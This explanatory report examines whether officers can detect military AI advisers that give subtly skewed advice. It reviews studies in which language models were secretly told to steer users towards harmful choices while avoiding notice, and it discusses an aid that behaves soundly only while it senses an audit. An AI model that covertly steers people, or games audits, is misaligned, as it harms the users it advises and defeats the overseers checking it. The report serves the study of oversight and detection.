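In more recent experiments, researchers have secretly given language models a side to favour or an aim to pursue. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 paper led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, reports two such experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards it.

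Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. According to The Transmitter, most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

This is unusually direct evidence about whether people notice a lean, and most did not. Writing an essay is very different from choosing a supply route, but the suggestions resemble skewed advice in that the bias appears only across the whole set. Each sentence can be a reasonable thing to say in support of one side of a contested issue.

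In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants considered hypothetical financial problems, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI. Some talked with a neutral AI, some with an AI instructed to promote a harmful option covertly, and some with an AI that had the same instructions and a set of psychological tactics.

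| Decision | AI adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Found the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
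| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The hidden aim roughly doubled the rate of harmful switches in financial decisions and more than tripled it in emotional ones. Adding tactics did not increase these rates, but it seems to have made more people suspicious in financial decisions. If so, an adviser that pursues its aim without obvious tactics could be just as effective and harder to notice.

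Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, so the last column counts only people who raised the subject unprompted. More would probably have mentioned it if asked. If mentions count as hits for the adviser with a hidden aim and as false alarms for the neutral one, d′ is 0.56 and c is 1.68 for emotional decisions without the added tactics. People could barely tell the two advisers apart and were very reluctant to voice suspicion. Even this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.41 across the three groups).

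Participants showed no sign of becoming more careful over the three scenarios. In the emotional scenarios, harmful switches were, if anything, more common towards the end (p = 0.06).

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found that signs of manipulation in an adviser's manner, such as flattery or pressure, are a poor guide to its influence. In their study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with an AI, such as whether to start investing. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. The researchers applied four existing automated methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. An officer trying to spot a hidden aim would have even fewer signs to judge by, since a planning aid may give only a route and a short justification.

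*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used a similar AI with 488 people. The AI tried to steer each person towards a harmful end, such as risky investments for someone who had asked about managing money. Participants rated a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. About half saw labels during the conversation that exposed the AI's tactics and aims.

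| Measure | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the AI's aim, in points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the AI had good intentions, out of 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

Without labels, people shifted towards the AI's aim and mostly believed that it meant well. They rated its bias just above the midpoint of the scale, which might mean that some people sensed a bias. But Smith and colleagues had no group that talked with an honest AI, and people might give any chatbot a similar rating.

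Whether people notice an AI's aim also depends on how the researchers set it up. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants often recognised the AI's intent because it was so overt. Smith and colleagues then made the AI subtler. In the main experiment, it used at most one tactic per reply and backed off when someone resisted. The results therefore apply to an AI that its designers had adjusted to avoid notice. A misaligned adviser might be clumsier or better at hiding its aim.

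The researchers themselves found the tactics hard to identify. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The experiment instead took its labels from the AI's own plan for each reply, which ordinary users would not have.

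Even people who saw the labels challenged the AI's intent in fewer than 5% of their messages, while they disputed the content of its advice in 28%. Disputing the content can work when the advice is plainly harmful, but it would work less well when all the facts are correct.

All of these advisers tried to steer participants within a single session. None of the participants received months of mostly sound advice that was skewed only in close calls, so the experiments don't test whether people can detect a pattern across many decisions. Such advice would presumably arouse less suspicion because each recommendation would apply much less pressure, but a long record would also give a careful user more cases to compare.

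Before revealing the hidden aim, Smith and colleagues asked every participant what the AI had been trying to achieve, but they have not formally analysed the answers. The 250 answers from people who saw no labels could show how many can name a hidden aim when asked directly. Researchers would also need answers from people who had talked with an honest AI, because someone who suspects every chatbot of trying to sell something would sometimes be right by luck.

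## Can officers learn from results that advice is skewed?

People learn to distrust an AI adviser that is always wrong if they find out the right answer after each piece of advice. Without that feedback, they follow it about as often as they follow one that is always right. Officers get only part of this feedback, because they usually learn how an operation went but not how it would have gone if they had rejected the advice. A skewed adviser would also make results only slightly worse, so officers who see those results are more likely to come to trust it than to notice the skew.

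### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn from an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

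The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser was right all four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants gave in.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows how often advisers persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

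| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (confident and right) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third (confident and right) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser far more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Even with feedback, 61% of people who were unsure of their answer switched to the advice of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

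None of these advisers was mostly right but skewed in one direction. The mixed adviser was wrong half the time, which feedback quickly exposes, and its errors didn't consistently favor any one outcome. The helpful adviser in the third experiment is a closer match, because it gave good advice four times and then bad advice once. Feedback made people more vulnerable to that adviser. It talked 67% of people who got feedback out of a right answer, compared with 38% of those who got none. Jones and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

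The people who gave in had good reason to, because feedback had twice shown them that they had been confident and wrong while the adviser was right. An officer who received perfect feedback on a mostly sound adviser would also learn to defer.

People without feedback noticed some of the false advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser changed the minds of 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted several false claims trusted the adviser no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, people can repeatedly succeed at case-level detection without achieving pattern-level detection.

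Feedback also did little to help participants tell why an adviser was bad, even once they had learned that it was. After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. For the unhelpful adviser, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The second explanation was true, since the model could have answered the questions correctly.

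The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. That may not hold for officers, since Israeli military personnel preferred information from human analysts. These participants were also students and online volunteers who earned nothing extra for right answers. But if officers started with high trust, a skewed adviser would give them few reasons to lose it.

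### How failures change checking and trust

When people do see an aid fail, they check it more carefully afterwards. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening a few readings, and the researchers had told them to because the aid was not perfect.

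At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This was its first error for half of the students, but the other half had already seen it misdiagnose the first fault. Nine of the students who had never seen it fail (20.4%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of those who had (4.5%). The difference was statistically significant, but the size of the effect is uncertain because so few students accepted the diagnosis.

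The early failure also made students check more, and the effect lasted. In the two groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. Students who saw the failure trusted the aid much less at first and then slowly regained trust, but they kept checking. A researcher relying on a questionnaire late in the session could therefore have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

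People can open a reading without taking it in. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their first experiment, with 42 other students using such aids, 18 accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. So we could not conclude from a log of opened files that officers had checked the advice.

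The simulator made failures obvious, because a warning light stayed red until the student ordered the right repair. Skewed advice comes with no such warning, so an aid that favours a particular road only when the options are almost equally good might never fail in a way that would make officers check it more.

Outcomes also affect how much trust people lose when an aid fails. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people looked at a series of pictures and later tried to pick out the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. Because there were only two pictures, they could also work out whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time,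 depending on the group.

| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

When participants started with the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out. But the outcome depended on whether the participant had followed the aid, so people may have been reacting partly to having been misled.

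People lose less trust in an aid when its bad advice turns out well. If an aid gives skewed advice about which of two nearly equal roads to take, the convoy will usually still arrive. The officer doesn't know the advice was skewed, so the aid would probably gain trust each time the convoy arrives.

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it, but a good aid succeeds much more often than it fails. With these averages, trust would keep rising as long as fewer than about a quarter of the recommendations visibly failed. The final trust ratings roughly fit this. They were 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%.

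Yang and colleagues also used a standard trust questionnaire, which includes items on whether the aid is deceptive and whether the user is suspicious of its intent. They report only the overall score, which rose from 51 for the least reliable aid to 65 for the most reliable. This score combines ratings of the aid's competence and its apparent intentions, so a capable aid with a hidden aim could score well.

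### What results a commander sees

In all these experiments, feedback came within seconds or minutes and concerned one decision. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, reflect many causes, or never come; command work has all three problems.

The supply-route aid shows how late feedback can come. Its skewed advice does harm mainly by making the brigade dependent on one set of roads, and the brigade may not discover this until the network fails or the enemy attacks it. By then, the officers who accepted the recommendations may have moved to other posts.

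Officers also see results only for the road they used, so they can't get the kind of feedback that helped Defense Department staff in Knode's study. Those results can also make the skew look justified. Once most convoys use the networked road, the brigade will probably send its escorts and repair crews there too. Convoys on that road will then do better, and the other road will get worse. After a few months, an officer who compares the two roads will find that the aid recommends the better one, although its own recommendations helped make that road better.

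The results officers record may also have little to do with the aid's aim. A headquarters might track whether convoys arrive on time and how many trucks they lose. An aid that steers business to one supplier, or keeps its own sensors in use, could do well on both measures.

### How much a run of bad results can show

Suppose the skew does affect the results officers record, so that convoys go badly 30% of the time with a sound aid and 35% of the time with a skewed one. An officer thinks there is a 1% chance that the aid is skewed. Over the next 100 convoys, 35 go badly, the average number for a skewed aid.

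Bayes' rule gives the right amount of suspicion after this evidence. It multiplies the odds that the aid is skewed by how much more likely each result is with a skewed aid than with a sound one. A bad result multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17. A good result multiplies them by 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93. For the whole run, the multiplier is

(0.35/0.30)^35 × (0.65/0.70)^65 ≈ 1.78

The odds that the aid is skewed rise from 1:99 to about 1.78:99, so the officer's suspicion should rise from 1% to only about 1.8%. An officer who is not alarmed by the 35 bad results is reading the evidence correctly. If convoys kept going badly at the same rate, a skewed aid would become as likely as a sound one only after about 800 convoys.

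An officer's initial suspicion affects their final judgment more than the results do. An officer who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the advice was skewed would put it at about 17% after the same 100 convoys. In Daly's experiment, a briefing about an attack halved how often people with a light workload accepted an aid's recommendations. A briefing could also raise an officer's initial suspicion of an AI adviser, but it would do so whether or not the advice was skewed.

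A difference of five percentage points is also a generous assumption. Suppose that the roads are nearly equal on one day in three, that the lean changes one choice in ten on those days, and that each changed choice adds five percentage points to the risk of a bad result. The overall rate of bad results then rises only from 30% to 30.17%. An officer who starts with a 1% suspicion that the aid is skewed would need to see roughly 700,000 convoys before a skewed aid seemed as likely as a sound one. The officer can learn far more from the aid's choices than from their results, because counting which road it picks in near ties would detect a lean of this size in only about 153 cases.

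So far, the officer has considered only whether the aid is sound or skewed, but in a war, bad results have more likely explanations than a skewed aid. Suppose the officer starts with an 80% chance that nothing has changed, 14% that the enemy has become more active, 5% that the aid's map data is out of date and 1% that the aid is skewed. For simplicity, only one of these can be true, and each of the last three would raise the rate of bad results from 30% to 35%.

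| Explanation | Before any results | After 100 convoys, 35 bad | After 1,000 convoys, 350 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 80% | 69.2% | 1.2% |
| More enemy activity | 14% | 21.6% | 69.1% |
| Outdated map data | 5% | 7.7% | 24.7% |
| Skewed aid | 1% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

After 1,000 convoys, the officer can be almost certain that something is wrong. But the probability that the aid is skewed has reached only 4.9%, and more results of the same kind could never raise it above 5%. All three possible causes would produce bad results at the same rate, so counting bad results can't change how likely the causes are relative to one another. More enemy activity stays 14 times as likely as a skewed aid.

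To get past this limit, the officer needs evidence that would look different depending on the cause. For example, a more active enemy should also hurt convoys that staff planned by hand, while a skewed aid should hurt only the convoys it helped plan. But a headquarters that has used the aid for every convoy has no hand-planned ones to compare, and no one would think to make the comparison without first suspecting the aid.

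### Two errors that came to light in the Iran war

Two cases from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran show what kinds of error people discover, though neither is evidence of a misaligned AI.

The first concerns an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), and officials discovered the error shortly before a planned operation to board the ship. CNN relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led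 US to board China ship*, 2026).

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an incident reported by CNN in which military planes were already in the air when an error came to light. Keating calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's report doesn't establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the mistake. That leaves the diagnosis uncertain, because automation bias requires contrary evidence that the analyst could have used, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether there was any.

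The second case is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war, in late February. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Investigators found two central failures, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and its systems did not exchange information. Keating similarly describes outdated data as the likely cause. The military was using Palantir's command-and-control software, the Maven Smart System, but seven months later the software's role in the strike was still unclear.

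Both errors were about facts. The ship either carried nuclear components or it didn't, and the building was a school. Both were also too serious to ignore, since one involved a possible clash with China and the other involved the deaths of more than a hundred children. A recommendation that is slightly worse than its alternative involves no factual error and no event that would lead to an inquiry.

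For the same reason, the two cases are weak evidence of how often the military catches errors in AI-assisted work. The public hears about an error only if someone discovers it and someone else discloses it. If analysts produced a hundred other flawed reports with less dramatic consequences, there may be no record of the flaws.

The Minab school was one of about 1,000 targets that the US military struck that day. Suppose that a targeting aid slightly favored one kind of lawful target over another. Each strike could be accurate and legally defensible, and no single result would give investigators a reason to look for the skew. At that pace, the officers approving the strikes would have little chance of seeing it either. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting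 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Minab investigation led Palantir to change its system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating. That is a sensible response to outdated data, but it would not correct a preference among targets whose data is up to date, because a second review would find nothing wrong with any of them.

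## Do explanations, second opinions and audits improve detection?

In one Army experiment, explanations gave people a fact to check and made them better at catching an aid's errors. In three other experiments, richer explanations or displays had little effect or mainly made people accept more advice, both good and bad. A second adviser that agrees with the first tends to reassure people even when both are wrong. Audits are better suited to detecting skewed advice because they examine many recommendations together, but the evidence for them comes more from calculation than from experiments.

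A measure improves detection only if it helps people tell bad advice from good (sensitivity), rather than just making them accept or reject more advice of both kinds (criterion). Counting the errors people catch doesn't distinguish these two effects, as the mixed results of the warnings about falsified data showed.

### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 participants, mostly students. Each participant supervised a convoy of one crewed and two robotic vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, a software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong suggestions from a commander's messages, which might report that a hazard had cleared.

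One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw all of this and how many hours old the information was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and the agent's reasons covered every hazard and how much weight the agent had given each one.

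The d′ and c values below are calculated from the group averages. A hit is rejecting a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. The values are rough because they treat each group of 20 as one person.

| Experiment | What people saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
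| First | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| First | With reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Second | Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Second | With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Second | With reasons and age of information | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, seeing the agent's reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds and barely increased rejections of right suggestions, so participants got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. This was probably because the reason gave them something to check. A participant who read that the agent was avoiding a bomb, for example, could look for a message saying that the road was clear.

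Adding the age of the information undid much of the gain. Wright and colleagues think people didn't know how to interpret a report that was four hours old, and deferred to the agent when in doubt. The group that did best also gave the agent the lowest average ratings for trust and usability, so a headquarters that chose the display its staff liked most would have chosen one that led to worse performance.

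In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. Among people who saw only the suggestion, those with the second experiment's fuller map accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing the surroundings reduces complacency. But the people with the fuller map also rejected more than four times as many right suggestions, and d′ barely changed. Seeing hazards on the suggested route seems to have made them more likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. Their overall scores were, if anything, slightly lower (13.2 out of 18, compared with 14.1).

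### Explanations with nothing to check

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed data from 126 online participants who each steered a ship among six others. One of the six was either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it, and participants had to work out which ship it was and which of the two it was doing. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time on average. Half of the participants also saw the aid's evidence, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

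The explanation raised trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but had no significant effect on accuracy. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 74% of the time with the explanation and 68% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seem to have read the explanation, because they paused longer when it first appeared.

One problem may be that the explanation came from the same count the aid had used to choose the ship. If a participant happened to sail in the same direction as a ship on patrol, the aid could wrongly identify that ship as a shadower, and the statement about the ship's last 15 moves would still be true.

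Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All saw a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Depending on the group, they also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or all of these.

Across the four groups, people overrode 30.5% of the advice. Correct advice made up 20.8 of those 30.5 percentage points, so about two overrides in three replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI much more than how well they chose when to follow it:

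| Measure | Verdict only | Explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Decisions improved because the AI was usually right and people followed it more. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than the participants did. An army that tested a display this way could conclude that it worked even though its officers were catching fewer errors than before. The Israeli personnel who approved more AI-recommended strikes after seeing more detail may have reacted the same way.

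Explanations seem to help more when they point to something outside the aid. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then chose a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made people trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. When the humans and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence scores to choose between their answers was hardly better than chance.

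### Is an explanation from a skewed adviser evidence?

An explanation is evidence that advice is sound only if a skewed adviser would be less likely than a sound one to give that explanation. Suppose the supply-route aid recommends the networked road and says, correctly, that the road's bridges are intact and its sensors give early warning of an ambush. When the roads are nearly equal, true reasons support either one, and a skewed aid can pick those that suit its choice.

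If sound and skewed aids would each produce a convincing explanation 95% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the officer's odds that the aid is skewed by 0.95/0.95, or 1. The explanation should therefore leave the officer exactly as suspicious as before. Checking its facts doesn't help, because the facts are right. The reasons in the first Army experiment were useful because the agent's errors were factual. It recommended avoiding a hazard that was no longer there.

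Explanations can reveal more if someone keeps and compares them. Suppose the aid recommends the networked road on Monday, citing its shorter travel time. On Thursday the other road is quicker, but the aid still recommends the networked road, now citing its better surface. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the aid's reasons change to support the same road.

A stricter version would make the aid state in advance how much weight it gives to time, surface and risk, so that staff could check whether its choices follow from those weights. The agent in the second Army experiment showed its weights with no clear benefit, but participants used them to judge one suggestion at a time. The check would also miss a skew if it were in the stated weights themselves, and the commander would then have to notice that the aid gave sensors too much weight.

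### Advisers that disagree

Officers could also ask someone else for a second opinion. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course. Their automated systems told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed its automated system, and the planes collided. The second opinion had revealed a conflict, but the crews had no common rule for resolving it.

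*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 126 undergraduates each chose one of three convoy routes through a hostile city. A map of past bombings and enemy territory favoured one route, and an intelligence officer recommended another in a short video. The students did not follow either source significantly more often than the other. Those who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less, but neither perceived risk nor workload predicted which route they took.

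Military professionals may have a firmer preference. In a French experiment, *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), 37 student pilots and 37 experienced fighter aircrew chose between two aerial images of a target, one from a soldier on the ground and the other from an AI-equipped drone. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and participants had five seconds to choose.

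When the soldier and the AI had the same stated reliability, the experienced aircrew chose the soldier's image 71% of the time, whether that figure was 20% or 90%. They chose it 89% of the time when the soldier's figure was higher, and still chose it 28% of the time when the AI's was higher.

Neither experiment measures detection. Both images in the French study fitted the description of the target, so neither was wrong, and the American students each made a single choice without learning the outcome. The French aircrew showed something closer to a criterion, a general readiness to prefer one source. That preference would lead them to reject some of an AI's skewed advice, but also some of its sound advice. It would not protect them if the human source had relied on an AI, as the analyst did in the false report about the Chinese ship.

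The stated reliability figures also had a strong influence. A skewed aid could legitimately receive a reliability figure of 90%, because it would rarely make an error that anyone could count.

### Advisers that agree

AI advice may be more dangerous when it agrees with people than when it conflicts with them. In the quiz tournament, one of the two AI teammates sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the humans while the other gave the right one. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of those cases. Stronger teams were especially prone to this, perhaps because they were surer of their first answer.

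Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect when the AI's verdict from a car's photographs matched its verdict from the car's technical details. People who were shown both matching verdicts overrode wrong advice less often, 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Yet the match was uninformative, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, but people seem to have treated them as independent evidence.

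How much a further adviser is worth depends on how closely its errors follow those of the others. Suppose k advisers each estimate how much fuel a convoy needs. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance of kσ² from the individual errors, plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

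σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

| Number of advisers | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.84σ² |
| 20 | 0.05σ² | 0.81σ² |

With a correlation of 0.8, five advisers are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of advisers can bring the variance below 0.8σ².

The formula covers only random error. If all five advisers recommend 0.1 truckloads too much for the networked road, their average is also 0.1 truckloads too high, however independent their other errors are. Averaging may even make matters worse, because the steadier estimates look more trustworthy but have the same lean. If only one of the five has the lean, the average contains a fifth of it, or 0.02 truckloads. Five copies of one model would therefore be a poor panel, since they would probably share any goal the model acquired in training. Models from five developers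 would be better, although they might have learned from much of the same data.

### Audits

An audit can look for the pattern that officers miss when they judge recommendations one by one. The simplest kind pools the recommendations given to different staff, which is how the clerk found a bias by adding up ten officers' tallies. The log has to record the estimates for both roads as well as the aid's choice, or nobody can identify the near ties later.

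People can judge an adviser by its record if they see the record. In the quiz tournament, teams could silence an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and they learned immediately whether its answers were right. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AIs, and those eight captured 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew every answer in advance. But 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have, often after it had already lost the team points. The teams were judging accuracy, but someone auditing an adviser for a skew has to count how often its choices favor each side.

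Pooling near ties is slow if they are rare, and someone must still specify how a sound aid would choose. Pooling can also miss a bias in the aid's estimates. If the aid underestimates travel time on the networked road by 20 minutes, a near tie looks like a clear advantage for that road and isn't counted. The auditor therefore needs travel times from another source.

A second kind of audit replays past cases through the aid. It is quick and works well for ordinary errors when the right answer is known, such as when a bridge turned out to be down. But cases with known answers tend to be the clear ones, in which a skewed aid gives sound advice.

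The auditor can get round this by having the aid judge each past near tie twice, once with the sensors on road A and once with the same sensors on road B. An aid that gave the sensors no weight would pick the same road both times, so each pair has a known answer even though neither road is clearly better. If the lean changes one choice in ten, as before, the aid's choice will follow the sensors in about 20% of the pairs. Fifteen pairs would then have a 96% chance of including at least one such switch (1 − 0.8^15), whereas an officer who watched 15 live near ties would have about a 9% chance of detecting the lean.

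This assumes the aid always gives the same answer to the same question. Language models often don't, so the auditor would also have to repeat unaltered cases to see how often the answer changes by itself, and would need more than 15 pairs.

Sensors are useful to a convoy, so a switch to the networked road doesn't by itself show that the aid is biased. The auditor could measure how much weight the aid gives the sensors by lengthening that road until the aid stops recommending it. Suppose the aid still recommends the road when it takes up to 12 minutes longer. A commander who couldn't say how often an aid should pick each of two nearly equal routes might well be able to say whether the sensors are worth 12 minutes.

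Replays have two other weaknesses. The auditor has to guess what the aid might favour; for example, altering the sensors would not reveal a preference for a supplier. A misaligned aid that could detect an audit might also give sound advice until the audit was over. Mixing altered cases with normal requests would make the audit harder to detect, but there would need to be a safeguard to prevent anyone from sending a convoy based on advice about an altered case.

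The third kind of audit gives the same cases to two aids and subtracts one set of recommendations from the other. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so here correlated errors make the comparison more precise. If both aids use the same faulty weather report, they make the same mistake, and it cancels out in the subtraction.

Suppose two aids recommend fuel with random errors of the same size as in the earlier example, and only one has the lean of 0.1 truckloads. Comparing their recommendations can reveal the lean even if nobody knows the right amount of fuel for any convoy. If the aids' errors are independent, a one-sided 5% test needs about 1,240 recommendations from each aid to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 250 from each.

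The best aid to compare with the audited one is therefore one that uses the same data but has a different origin, and so is unlikely to share its bias. Such an aid may be hard to find, and staff would still have to work out which of the two was biased.

### Who is expected to check

Audits need people with the time and authority to carry them out, and armed forces differ in what they expect of the people who use automation. Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared two American air-defence systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems can track and engage aircraft or missiles faster than people could alone. The report describes the Army's approach to its Patriot missiles as biased towards the system, and the Navy's approach to Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers,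 as biased towards the human. Patriot crews normally let the automation work, while Aegis crews normally direct it.

Both approaches have had accidents. The Patriot accidents of 2003 involved too much reliance on automation, while the crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, relied on it too little. A handful of accidents can't show which approach is safer, but they fit the idea that an organisation can set its operators' criterion through training and through what it treats as normal. The West Point cadets may have learned a similar habit.

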